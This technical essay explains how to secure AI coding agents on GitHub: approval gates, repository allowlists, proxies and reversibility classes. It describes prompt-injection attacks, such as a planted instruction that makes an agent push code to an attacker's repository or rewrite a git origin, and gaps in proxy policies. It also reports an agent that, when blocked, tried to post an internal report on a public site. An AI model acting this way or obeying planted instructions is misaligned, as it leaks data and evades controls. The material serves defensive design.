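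Waiting for someone to click approve delays the test results. On 13 March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets repository administrators skip the approval so that the workflows start immediately. GitHub acknowledged the security risk and kept the approval on by default.

Skipping approval seems reasonable where the checks have no access to secrets and cannot write to anything important. Acme could do this by separating its tests from its deployment and giving the deployment key only to a workflow that runs after a merge. This protects the key better than requiring approval does, because it doesn't depend on somebody spotting a malicious test.

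GitHub also relies on the approval to stop workflows from running unattended when one automation triggers another. Administrators can set Copilot cloud agent to start on a schedule or in response to an event, and a pull request from one such automation could trigger the next. An administrator who turns off the approval to save time on tests loses this protection too.

Pull requests from Agentic Workflows don't trigger checks by default. An author who wants checks can supply an extra token, which the system uses to push an empty commit that starts them. There may now be another way, since the newsletter Main Branch reported that from 11 June 2026 workflows can run on pull requests created by bots once somebody with write access approves.

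Claude Code on the web pushes with the developer's credentials, so GitHub presumably starts the checks as it would for her own work. With an optional feature called auto-fix, the agent also watches a pull request and, when a check fails or a reviewer comments, can push a correction and reply from the developer's GitHub account. Some teams use tools that deploy software when a person with the right access posts a certain comment. Anthropic warns that the agent's replies can trigger these tools, and suggests disabling auto-fix for repositories where a comment can deploy infrastructure. On such a team, giving an agent a tool that only posts comments may also let it deploy.

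### Who may approve the change

Required review applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, so that neither the author nor the reviewer can merge a change alone. But if a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it herself, no second person has looked at it.

GitHub closes this gap for Copilot cloud agent by not counting the requester's approval towards the number of approvals a repository requires. When an automation starts the agent, the requester is the person who created the automation. The rule has no effect if acme/shop doesn't require approvals, because then the developer can merge the pull request without one.

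The rule is less clear when the agent changes an existing pull request. GitHub's wording covers the person who asked the agent to create the pull request. It doesn't seem to cover a colleague who asks the agent to rework the developer's pull request and then approves the result, so a cautious team would have a third person review it.

With Claude Code on the web, the developer opens the pull request under her own name, and GitHub never lets people approve their own pull requests. In Agentic Workflows, the writing job normally uses an automation account, so the person who started the run isn't the pull request's author on GitHub and may be able to approve it. Acme could deal with this by requiring approval from a particular team.

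Reviewers also need to know that an agent wrote the code. Copilot cloud agent's commits list Copilot as the author and the person who made the request as co-author, and link to the session log. Claude Code adds a similar link to its commits and pull requests, but users can turn it off.

### Files that change the rules

Some files in a repository, such as workflow files, affect what happens to later changes. The CODEOWNERS file names the people who must review changes to particular parts of the code. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md tell agents how to work in the repository, so an attacker who gets one sentence into such a file can influence every later run. Package manifests list the outside software that a project installs, some of which may be malicious.

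By default, Agentic Workflows refuses patches that change any of these files or common documents, such as README.md, that agents often read for background. An author can instead have the system open an issue asking a person to review the change, or allow such patches outright. If the system doesn't recognise a value in the author's setting, it refuses the patch, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. Workflow files have a second safeguard, because the token that GitHub automatically gives each job cannot change them.

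An allowlist of files can be stricter still. If acme/shop has its code in a folder called "src" and its tests in another, Acme could permit changes only in "src". The writing job would then reject a patch that deleted the failing test. The agent could still make the test pass with bad code, and it could no longer fix a test that was wrong.

GitHub mainly relies on the reviewer to notice changes that Copilot cloud agent makes to workflow files. Acme could add protection by listing the workflow folder and the CODEOWNERS file in CODEOWNERS, then using branch protection to require approval from the owners named there. The same rule would cover pull requests from Claude Code on the web.

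### Too many pull requests, and bad ones

To keep an agent from flooding a project with drafts, Agentic Workflows allows one pull request per run unless the author raises the limit. It also refuses patches that touch more than 100 files or exceed 1,024 kilobytes. The author can set drafts to close automatically after a chosen period. These limits apply to each run, so they wouldn't stop an attacker who could start hundreds of runs by opening hundreds of issues. Acme would also need to restrict who can start the workflow, as GitHub does for Copilot cloud agent by requiring write access.

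The size limit also helps with quality, since a reviewer can hardly read a hundred-file patch very carefully. For a fix to one test, Acme could lower the limit to five files.

Limits on merging don't help if a reviewer accepts a harmful patch. Before it finishes a pull request, Copilot cloud agent scans its code for security flaws and secrets, checks new outside packages against a database of known problems, and has a separate Copilot tool review the change. Some or all of these checks can be turned off for a repository. They are most useful against recognisable faults, such as a password in the code or a package with a known problem. If the agent fixes Acme's failing test by giving some customers the wrong discount, the scans cannot detect that the shop intended a different one.

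There is separate evidence on whether a human reviewer would notice. If nobody does, the session logs can help Acme trace the change later, but by then customers may have paid the wrong prices.

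## Published designs: adapters that check repository and destination

An agent limited to draft pull requests can still open one in the wrong repository or post private text in a public one. An adapter can prevent much of this by checking each request's destination before carrying it out, and GitHub has published detailed rules for these checks. Programs in the agent's sandbox can also send data over the network without using the adapter, so a proxy has to check where that data goes.

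### Seven stages before a change

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a separate writing job makes changes on GitHub after the agent has finished. The working draft that GitHub published on 1 October 2026 requires this job to take each of the agent's requests through seven stages in order:

1. The job checks the request against its schema. A request to open an issue, for instance, must have a title and a body.
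2. It counts the requests of each type. If there are more than the workflow's author allows, it refuses every request of that type.
3. It sanitises the text. Among other things, it removes invisible characters and HTML comments, which could carry hidden instructions to the next agent that reads the text. It also disarms a command such as "/deploy" at the start of a comment, which some teams' tools would obey.
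4. It checks the domains of links and images. If the author has listed permitted domains, the job replaces any other address with a notice.
5. It checks the target repository against the author's allowlist.
6. It resolves references. An agent can use a temporary label to refer to an issue that it has requested but that doesn't exist yet. The job replaces the label with the real issue number, or refuses the request if it can't.
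7. It calls GitHub's API to make the change.

If a request r fails any of the first six stages, the job must not make the API call for it:

valid(r) = false ⇒ call(r) never happens

An adapter has to run its checks before it makes a change on GitHub, because the change takes effect at once. A new comment may trigger other workflows, and GitHub may email it to everyone following the issue. If the adapter found a problem afterwards, it could delete the comment but could not recall the emails.

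When requests of one type exceed their limit, GitHub refuses all of them, because carrying out only some could leave the work in an inconsistent state. So if a planted instruction makes the agent ask for one issue too many, Acme loses the legitimate issues as well. A failure at any other stage affects only the request concerned.

The link check is off unless the author lists domains, which goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults. It also skips text formatted as code, so a reader could copy a harmful address from there.

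### The repository allowlist

The repository check requires a target to have the form owner/name, such as acme/shop, and to match an entry on the list exactly, including capitals. Wildcards don't work. GitHub ignores capitals in repository names, so the check will refuse "Acme/Shop" even though it is the same repository. This mistake is better than wrongly accepting a target, since a user will notice the refusal and correct the name.

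An author can write a general list and also a list for one type of request. The job applies them as follows:

- If there is a list for this type of request, the job uses only that list.
- Otherwise, it uses the general list.
- If there is no list at all, the agent can change only the repository where the workflow runs.

Suppose Acme's general list includes acme/docs and acme/website, but its list for new issues includes only acme/docs. The agent may then comment on an issue in acme/website but may not open one there.

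The draft is inconsistent about workflows with no list. Its security rules confine them to their own repository, but its description of the general list treats an empty list as no restriction, and according to a warning in an appendix, a workflow without a list permits "arbitrary targets". A workflow author who wants the stricter behaviour should test for it by sending a request to another repository.

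GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, a guide for workflow authors, adds that the default target is allowed even if it is not on the list. An author can also set the target to "*", which lets the agent name any repository. The only limit is then the token of the job that makes the changes, so a token for all forty of Acme's repositories would let the agent direct changes to any of them.

### Six requests from acme/shop

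Suppose that acme/shop is private, and that a workflow there looks for bugs and reports them as issues. Some bugs belong in acme/tracker, a private repository where Acme plans its work, and some in acme/docs, which holds its public documentation. The author writes:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  github-token: ${{ secrets.ISSUES_TOKEN }}
  create-issue:
    max: 2
    allowed-repos: [acme/tracker, acme/docs]
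```

The table shows how the count limit and the repository check would treat six separate runs.

| What the agent requests | What the job does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One issue, with no repository named | Opens it in acme/shop | A workflow may always use its own repository |
| One issue in acme/tracker | Opens it | The name is on the list |
| One issue in acme/payments | Refuses it, with error E004 | The name is not on the list, even if the token covers it |
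| One issue in `https://github.com/acme/tracker` | Refuses it | The target is not in the form owner/name |
| Three issues in acme/tracker | Refuses all three, with error E002 | The limit is two |
| One issue in acme/docs that quotes private code from acme/shop | Finds nothing wrong with the name | The list permits acme/docs, whatever the text says |

An adapter could extract the name from a full address, but the extraction code might contain a mistake that an attacker could exploit. Refusing full addresses is simpler, and the agent can easily supply the name instead.

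The issue that quotes private code would leak it. The repository list cannot prevent this, because it covers only where the agent may write, not what the agent has read. The adapter also needs to compare who can read the source with who can read the destination.

### Private text in public places

Let R(x) be the set of people who can read repository x. Text drawn from a source s can safely go to a destination d if everyone who can read d can also read s:

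R(d) ⊆ R(s)

If the text draws on several sources, this has to hold for each of them. Anyone can read acme/docs, but only Acme's staff can read acme/shop, so code from acme/shop may not go into acme/docs. Comparing only the labels "public" and "private" is simpler but less exact, because it would let an agent copy text from a repository that five people can read into one open to the whole company.

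GitHub added a rule based on these labels to its draft on 29 September 2026. By default, a workflow that can process private data may not send that data to public repositories. The rule also covers public workflow logs, since an error message can contain private text. Authors can opt out with a setting called "private-to-public-flows". The program that prepares the workflow rejects this setting in strict mode and gives a warning otherwise. The repository allowlist still applies after an opt-out.

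Under the default rule, the job should refuse the issue that quotes private code. It may well also refuse a harmless report of a spelling mistake in acme/docs, because the draft doesn't explain how the system would identify which text came from a private source. If Acme opts out to let the harmless report through, the private code can go through too.

Acme could avoid this by running a second workflow in acme/docs, with an agent that can read only public repositories. Workflow authors can limit the agent's GitHub tools to public repositories, the current repository or a list of names. Without a limit, the tools can read everything their token covers. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, the limit applies to both GitHub's tool server and its command-line program, and never gives an agent more access than its token does.

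Anthropic uses a classifier for the same problem. Before an agent makes a push or pull request, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. The agent was only looking for another way to deliver the report, and no attacker was involved.

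A classifier can read the text as well as the address, so it could let the spelling report through and stop the private code, but it will also miss some leaks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with artificial attacks, some of which tried to send data out. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information, including whether each repository was public, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the repository information helped. Anthropic had also seen some of the tested attacks while making the changes.

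### Where the adapter gets the target

An allowlist gives little protection if the agent can change what a permitted name refers to. The adapter should therefore take the target from settings fixed before the agent started, or from the event that started the workflow.

For comments, GitHub requires the writing job to use the issue that triggered the workflow and ignore any other number the agent supplies. The agent can choose the issue only if the author explicitly allows it. On 12 September 2026, GitHub added similar rules to the draft for adding labels, removing labels and updating issues, each in a separate revision. A team that writes its own adapter should check the destination for every tool.

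Pull requests are harder to protect, because the system has to find the folder that contains the agent's copy of the target repository. The agent can write anywhere in its workspace, including the settings file that git keeps in each repository. This file gives the address of the remote, usually under the name "origin". Suppose Acme also lets the agent propose changes to acme/tracker. GitHub's draft describes an attack that could go like this:

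1. A planted instruction persuades the agent to create a new folder and write in its settings that its origin is acme/tracker.
2. The agent requests a pull request for acme/tracker, which passes the allowlist.
3. The system searches the workspace for a copy of acme/tracker, finds the false one and prepares the patch from it.

The settings file can also name programs for git to run, such as one that watches for changed files. If the system runs an ordinary git command in the false folder while holding a GitHub token, it may start the attacker's program with access to that token. The draft describes the server that searches the workspace as holding the token. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's diagram, where the server beside the agent has no access to GitHub's API.

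GitHub's main defence is a list of folders that it generates before the agent runs. The system must consult this list first and may search the workspace only if the list has no usable entry for the repository. The search must stay inside the workspace, ignore remotes on other hosts and use a git command that only reads the address. The system must also check the allowlist before it uses the folder it finds.

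GitHub admits that some risk remains. A false address can still make the system take the patch from the wrong folder, although the agent already controls the content of its patches. A small file in a folder can point git to data outside the workspace. The system also pushes to whatever address is set as "origin" in the folder, though it could construct the address from the approved name. Git allows separate addresses for fetching and pushing, so checking only the fetch address would not show where a push will go. Acme's adapter should construct the address itself and never read it from the agent's files.

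### Proxies that see the host, and proxies that see the path

Repository checks apply only to requests that go through the adapter. If the agent has network access through its shell, a proxy has to restrict which connections the shell can make.

The simplest destination check permits or refuses whole hosts. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it normally sends the host's name before the encryption starts, so a proxy can read the name without decrypting anything. The proxy cannot read the rest of the address or what the program sends. As GitHub's *SSL Bump* explains, the default firewall for Agentic Workflows works this way, so it can permit github.com but cannot limit the agent to one organisation's pages there.

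A program can also misstate the host through domain fronting. It announces a permitted host and then, inside the encrypted connection, asks for a different one that the same provider serves. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, which describes the sandbox for Claude Code on a developer's own machine, warns that domain fronting could get past the sandbox's proxy and that permitting a broad domain such as github.com can let data out.

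To see more, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate, which the programs in the sandbox must trust, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. It can then read each request's method (the kind of operation, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting) and path (the part of the address after the host). GitHub's *Network Permissions* shows how to turn on decryption for Agentic Workflows and permit only certain paths. The proxy can also read every password and token in the decrypted traffic, so it needs careful protection itself.

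The same domain entry can permit different addresses in different lists. In the firewall for Copilot cloud agent, permitting a domain also permits all its subdomains, according to GitHub, whereas in the link check for Agentic Workflows, a plain domain covers only itself. An administrator who copied a list from the link check to the firewall would permit subdomains they had not intended to.

As of May 2026, if the sandbox fails to start on a developer's own machine, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the agent's commands without it. Users who want Claude Code to stop instead have to change a setting. The sandbox's network limits also apply only to shell commands and the programs they start, so Claude Code's separate tool for fetching web pages needs its own rules.

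### Granting one repository in OpenShell

NVIDIA's tutorial *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows how a path-level proxy works. The proxy is part of OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes. It blocks Claude Code's push because the read-only default policy does not permit PUT requests to the path of the agent's script, and it records this reason.

The user then writes a new policy for a single repository. For git itself, the policy permits requests to list branches, download commits and upload commits. Each rule contains the repository's full path, so the proxy refuses the same requests for any other repository. The policy takes effect without a restart, and the agent's next attempt succeeds.

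NVIDIA suggests having a second agent, outside the sandbox, draft this policy from the reason for the refusal. The tutorial tells the user to copy that reason from the sandboxed agent's reply. If a planted instruction had misled the sandboxed agent, its reply could also mislead the second agent. Copying the reason from the proxy's log would be safer. Either way, the user should read the policy before applying it, as NVIDIA advises.

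The example policy permits every method on the repository's part of the API, including merging pull requests. It also can't limit the agent to one branch, because a push to any branch uses the same path, with the branch's name in the request body. Acme would have to protect its main branch on GitHub or use a proxy that can parse git's own messages.

GitHub's other API, GraphQL, uses one path, "/graphql", for every repository and operation, and puts the details in the request body. In April 2026, NVIDIA's example permitted any POST request to that path. By May, the proxy also read the body, and the example permitted all reading, but the only changes it permitted were creating an issue, updating an issue and adding a comment. None of these rules specifies a repository. NVIDIA states that the policy denies API access to unlisted repositories, but its tutorial uses a classic token, which can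 cover all of a user's repositories. The agent could apparently use GraphQL to read any of them and comment on their issues.

The agent may have an even simpler way around the policy. The policy lets Python connect to github.com and api.github.com so that it can install packages, and these entries name only the host. If they work as they appear to, the agent could write a Python program that uses the token to change any repository the token covers. For Acme, a token limited to acme/shop would close both gaps, even if nobody had noticed them in the policy.

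### Checking an address

Some adapters fetch web pages or send messages for the agent, which means they have to check an address the agent wrote. Suppose Acme gives its agent a tool that can read pages from docs.example. The tool should check the address at several points:

1. It should parse the address into its parts and compare the whole host name with the list. In `https://docs.example@evil.example/`, the host is evil.example, because anything before the "@" is a user name. A check that only looked for "docs.example" somewhere in the text would accept it.
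2. It should simplify the path before comparing it. The path `/repos/acme/shop/../payments` begins with a permitted repository but leads to a different one, since ".." means "go up one level". Attackers can also write the dots in an encoded form.
3. It should look up the host's numerical address and refuse any that belongs to the company's internal network or to the machine itself. Cloud machines often have a special internal address from which programs can obtain credentials.
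4. It should connect to the numerical address it has just checked. If it looks up the name again, whoever controls the name can answer with a harmless address the first time and an internal one the second.
5. If the server replies with a redirect, which tells the client to go to another address, the tool should repeat all these checks on the new address. It should also remove any credential before going to a different host.

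The tool should then build its request from the parts it has checked. If it passes the original text to another program, that program may parse the text differently and contact another host.

The lookup matters most when a list permits any public site or uses wildcards, because an attacker can then use a domain name they control. With a short list of well-known hosts, redirects are the more likely problem. A proxy that handles all the sandbox's traffic will check each redirected request as a new one. A tool that fetches pages while running outside the sandbox has to check redirects itself, and many programming libraries follow them automatically.

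When somebody renames a repository, GitHub redirects requests from the old name to the new one until someone creates another repository under the old name. An adapter can guard against reaching the wrong repository by storing the permanent number GitHub gives each repository and checking it along with the name.

### Permitted hosts that accept uploads

Even a correct host check won't stop data from leaking if anyone can upload to that host. Suppose Acme permits github.com so that its agent can download packages. An attacker can create a public repository there and plant an instruction for the agent to push Acme's code to it. A host-level proxy allows the push because github.com is a permitted host.

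Removing the agent's GitHub token doesn't solve this, because the attacker can include their own token in the planted instruction, and GitHub will then accept the push as the attacker's. File-storage services and package registries have the same weakness, because many customers share one host and each can read what arrives in their own account.

A path-level proxy can permit downloads from the repositories Acme needs and refuse everything else on the same host. Some services put the account name only in the request body or in a credential, so the proxy would have to read those too. Or Acme could copy the packages to its own server and let the agent reach only that server. The agent could still put private text into the addresses it requests, but only Acme would see the server's logs.

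### Permitted text in a permitted place

None of these checks can determine whether the agent should send a particular text, so it may still send one it shouldn't. GitHub accepts this risk in its draft and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

Suppose the agent finds a security flaw in acme/docs, whose code is already public, and opens an accurate issue about it there. The request has the right form, stays within the limit and names a permitted repository. The visibility rule doesn't block it because it contains no private text, but the issue exposes the flaw to attackers before Acme has fixed it.

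Before putting a workflow into use, Acme can run it in GitHub's staged mode, in which the writing job shows the changes it would make without making them. The developer could then see that the agent would publish security flaws, and change its instructions. After she turns staged mode off, the job will post whatever passes the checks unless Acme adds an approval gate.

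## Published designs: a separate approval step for irreversible actions

Acme's three narrow tools cannot delete a branch, deploy a release or refund a customer. If a developer wants an agent's help with such work, the agent can file a request through an approval gate. Each request takes somebody's time, so Acme needs a rule for which actions go through the gate. One sensible test is whether anyone could undo the action.

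### Three conditions for undoing an action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring exactly what was there before:

- A version history, or a copy made before the action, contains the complete prior state.
- Whoever took the action already has the authority to put that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

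Suppose an agent deletes "old-discounts", a branch of acme/shop. The first condition holds if the adapter recorded the branch's last commit, not just its name, and someone still has a copy of the branch's commits. The second condition depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can delete branches but not create them cannot reverse its own mistake, even if a developer could do it in a minute. Narrow tools can therefore make an action harder for the agent to undo, so it is a good idea to design a restore tool along with a delete tool. The third condition probably holds in a private repository, unless another program reacted to the deletion.

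### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five Reversibility Classes. In the table, the git and database examples show the labels Waghmare and Sufi gave to real tools, while the publishing and payment examples illustrate the definitions.

| Class | What recovery takes | Git and databases | Publishing and payments | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Run a read-only query | Preview a post | Act |
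| R1, restorable | Putting back the saved state, with all three conditions met | Make a commit in a local repository | Edit a private draft after saving the old version | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A further step that reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Create a table | Make a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
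| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clear the changes selected for the next commit | Pay the wrong account when only the bank can recall the money | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Run a query that changes data, with no saved copy | Publish a private file | Never act without explicit authorisation |

If an action has several effects, the one that is hardest to undo determines its class. An unclassified tool counts as R4, in keeping with fail-safe defaults.

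People can reasonably disagree about the classes. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to outsiders as R4. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it contained Acme's payment settings. Acme can't know in advance which mistake an agent will make, so R4 is the safer default for email to outsiders.

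The right class can also change over time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each tool a fixed label in *MemTX*, their system for managing agents' shared memory, but acknowledge that this doesn't work for a refund, which becomes harder to reverse once it settles.

### One tool in several classes

A tool's name often isn't enough to determine its class. GitHub's "updateRefs" API operation can create, update or delete branches, depending on its arguments. Its "force" argument permits an update that discards commits. Creating a branch would usually be R1, since the agent can delete it. Deleting a branch or forcing an update would be R4 if nobody has kept a copy of the lost commits.

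Waghmare and Sufi handle this by giving each tool the class of its broadest effect, then adding rules that lower the class for particular arguments. Each of these rules has to describe a narrow form known to be safe. Checking that a database query begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, isn't enough, because the query may call a function that changes something. An edit tool with a preview option is easier to handle, because a rule can check that the preview is on before lowering the class.

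The Model Context Protocol has a simpler system, called tool annotations. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool:

| Hint | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite something | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
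| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

By default, a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* says that, as with other tool descriptions, applications shouldn't rely on hints from an untrusted server. The hints also apply to a whole tool, so they can't distinguish creating a branch with "updateRefs" from deleting one. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether to add annotations that a server could set at run time, and its charter mentions six separate proposals for changing the system.

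### Tests of the classes

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers, with AI assistance, including 333 as R0 and 115 as R4. They then translated the tools' own annotations into the same classes and were able to compare them with the labels for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. If Acme required approval for R2 and above and relied on the annotations, it would require approval for 41 tools labelled below R2 and skip it for 20 labelled R2 or higher. Ten tools labelled irreversible were annotated as read-only.

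The labels could be wrong too. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of these ratings matched the original labels, while 67 were higher and six were lower. This is not an independent test of accuracy, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and saw the proposed ratings. But it suggests that the classes depend heavily on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the result. Acme would do better to classify its own few tools than to copy someone else's labels.

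The software assigned the expected class in all 738 checks of its rules. The expected classes came from those same rules, so the checks test only whether the program follows them and don't assess the judgments behind them.

Waghmare and Sufi also examined 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks of simulated tasks to see where different gates would have paused. Their gate requires approval at R2 and above. Once the agent has read any data, the gate also treats every tool that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an allowlist. They compared this gate with a simple rule that requires approval before every write.

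| Measure | Reversibility gate | Read/write rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attack actions that would have needed approval, out of 29 | 29 | 18 |
| Approvals requested in 1,209 harmless runs | 1,904 | 1,895 |

An attack succeeded in 47 runs, but Waghmare and Sufi could link it to a particular action in only 29. All 11 extra attack actions come from treating web-page requests as a possible way to send data out. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these requests as ordinary reading, the gate's score fell to 18. The benefit therefore came from considering destinations, and the classes did not reduce the number of approvals. Nobody approved or refused anything in these replays, so the results don't show how many attacks a real gate would have stopped.

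### Building a gate

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if a hijacked agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. They borrow the second requirement from European payment rules, which tie an approval code to the amount and the payee, so that changing either invalidates the code. Their design, Agent Step-Up, meets both requirements with a gateway on a separate machine and an approval page on the user's phone.

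Acme could build a gate along these lines, with an added check on the state of whatever the action would change:

1. The agent proposes an action through a tool that can only file a request.
2. The adapter fixes the exact arguments, looks up the current state of the target and stores both where the agent can't edit them.
3. An approver other than the requester sees a description that the adapter generates from the stored request. The approver answers through a channel the agent can't write to.
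4. The approval covers that action once and expires after a short time.
5. Just before carrying out the action, the adapter checks that the target is still in the recorded state.
6. A separate executing step, which alone holds the credential, carries out the stored action.

The approval has to identify the stored request precisely. The adapter can do this with a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes. Let h be the digest that the approver accepted, T the expiry time and s the recorded state. The executing step may carry out action a at time t only if:

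digest(a) = h, t < T, state(t) = s, and nobody has used the approval before

In Agent Step-Up, the user's phone signs a value computed from the digest. If the agent later sends different arguments with the same approval number, the gateway refuses to run the action. The fields listed for the digest don't include the target's current state, so Acme would have to add that itself.

An approval should count as used even if the action fails, as it does in *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do. An action can appear to fail after it has taken effect, for example if a payment goes through but the connection breaks before the reply arrives. If the agent then reused the approval, it could pay the customer twice.

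The description shown to the approver matters as much as the digest, because if the agent writes it, the approver is agreeing to the agent's account of the action. A hijacked agent could ask to email a report to the developer's boss without mentioning a blind copy to an attacker. Agent Step-Up lists every recipient and puts the agent's explanation in a collapsed box labelled as untrusted. It also flags invisible characters, which an attacker could use to push a dangerous command out of view.

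A hijacked agent might instead keep sending approval requests until someone gives in. Agent Step-Up allows only one pending request per session by default and locks out a requester after three refusals. To stop an agent from splitting a large payment into small ones, it requires new approval once a user has taken more than five actions, or actions totaling more than 200 dollars, within ten minutes.

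The phone can't show what it is signing, so the approver still has to trust the page the gateway supplies. A careless approver can also accept a harmful action that the page describes correctly. Separate studies cover how often that happens.

### A branch that moves after approval

Suppose the developer asks an agent to tidy up acme/shop, and it decides that "old-discounts" is no longer needed. It calls a tool named "request_branch_deletion" with the branch's name and a reason. The adapter checks that the branch is not protected, asks GitHub which commit it points to, and stores this request:

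```yaml
operation: delete_branch
repository: acme/shop
branch: old-discounts
expected_commit: a1c3
requested_by: agent run 5812
expires: 15:00
```

The adapter uses the stored request to prepare a page with the branch's last author, the date of the last commit and the number of commits that exist on no other branch. The number of commits is the most useful because it shows how much work the deletion could lose. The agent's reason for the deletion appears separately.

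The afternoon then goes as follows:

1. At 14:00, a colleague approves the deletion of old-discounts at commit a1c3.
2. At 14:10, another developer, who is still using the branch, pushes commit b7d9 to it.
3. At 14:15, the executing step asks GitHub to delete the branch.

If the approval covered only the branch's name, GitHub would delete the new commit too. To prevent this, the executing step can call GitHub's "updateRefs" with the approved commit, a1c3, in the "beforeOid" field. GitHub then checks the commit and deletes the branch in one operation, so nobody can push between the check and the deletion. Because the branch now points to b7d9, GitHub rejects the deletion. The agent has to file a new request, and the approver will see that somebody worked on the branch that afternoon.

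An approval for "all branches older than a year" would be harder to make safe. The adapter should turn the request into a list of branches and commits before anyone approves it. "updateRefs" makes all the changes in a request or none of them, so if one branch had moved, none would be deleted. Acme might prefer to send each deletion separately.

### When the executed action differs

Many tools for building agents lack some of these protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them and were able to test whether eight approval mechanisms prevented changes to an action after it was approved. Three did, one did so only partly, and four did not. LangGraph, for example, runs whatever arguments are in its saved state when the agent resumes, so someone who can edit that state after approval could replace "old-discounts" with another branch. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state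 allowed an action to run twice on the same approval. The tests covered the documented mechanisms, and a team can add its own protections.

The same command can also have different effects. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, gave Claude Code permission to run only `git commit -m "wip"` in a repository with a commit hook. A hook is a script that git runs automatically, and this one added every changed file to the commit. In nine of 20 runs, the commit included an edit to a notes file that the command didn't mention. No attacker was involved, but Wang had planted the hook, so the 45% rate doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary repositories.

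Wang then built a token that ties an approval to details such as the command, the agent and the session. In replays of the recorded runs, it stopped a helper agent from using the main agent's approval. It also stopped reuse of an approval in a later session, although Wang simulated the earlier session. The token prevented only one of the nine unwanted commits, because the agent had added a second command. In the other eight, the agent ran exactly the approved command. In the earlier notation, an approval can fix the argument x, but E(shell, x) still depends on the hooks and programs installed on the machine. A narrow tool that creates the commit itself, on a machine where the agent can't install hooks, can have far fewer unexpected effects. Wang's paper is a working draft that covers a single product.

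Deployments have a similar problem. A workflow file may contain only the command `terraform apply`, which creates whatever cloud resources other files describe. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied the history of 20 public repositories. Of the 542 commits that changed a file the approved operation would read, 296 left the approved file unchanged, so a check on that file would have missed them. In one demonstration, Hossen gave a deployed program permission to write to a storage bucket without altering the approved workflow.

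The simplest remedy is to approve a specific commit, which determines the contents of every file in the repository, and to run exactly that commit. Any later change requires a new approval, so this doesn't suit a standing permission to run the same command for weeks. For standing permissions, Hossen proposes recording a digest of every file the operation is set up to read. With this method, about one commit in ten in the 20 repositories would have required a new approval.

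The gate also shouldn't rely on the agent to list the files. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, included every necessary file in the workspace in 59 of 62 runs. In two of the other three, they recorded a Terraform deployment without any Terraform files, and nothing in the record showed that they were missing.

### Deployment environments

GitHub has a built-in approval step for deployments. An administrator creates an environment, such as "production", and names its required reviewers. When a workflow reaches a job that uses the environment, the job waits until a reviewer approves or rejects it. Acme's agent could prepare a release and start the workflow without being able to complete the deployment.

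According to GitHub, an administrator can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, but only one of them has to approve. By default, a reviewer who started the deployment can also approve it. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) introduced an option to prevent this. As with pull requests, the developer may still be able to approve her own request if the agent works from a separate account.

Older GitHub documentation also says that a job can't get the environment's secrets until a reviewer approves it. If Acme stores its deployment key nowhere else, only the approved job can use the key, as in the last step of the gate above.

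GitHub doesn't guarantee that the job deploys what the reviewer looked at. Each workflow run is associated with a commit, but Hossen notes that some workflows fetch a branch by name after the approval, so they deploy whatever the branch contains by then. Acme's workflow should fetch the run's own commit. It should also check that production is still running the version the reviewer expected, since another release may have gone out during the wait.

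According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the Free, Pro and Team plans offer required reviewers only for public repositories. A company with private code needs GitHub Enterprise to use them, and the cost may be an obstacle.

### Making the action reversible instead

Zhai and colleagues argue that only better tools, not a better model or planner, can remove the burden of undoing a bad action. Tools can do this by offering ways to reverse an action or by leaving irreversible steps until last. This can also reduce the number of approvals people have to give.

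For branches, Acme could use delayed deletion. The adapter would create a branch called "archive/old-discounts" at the same commit and delete the original. With "updateRefs", it could do both in one request, so GitHub would never delete the branch without keeping the copy. A scheduled program that the agent can't control would remove the archive after 30 days. The agent could then delete branches without approval, and a mistake could be undone if somebody noticed it within those 30 days. An approval step depends on the approver's attention when the request arrives, while delayed deletion gives everyone who uses the branch time to notice that it's gone.

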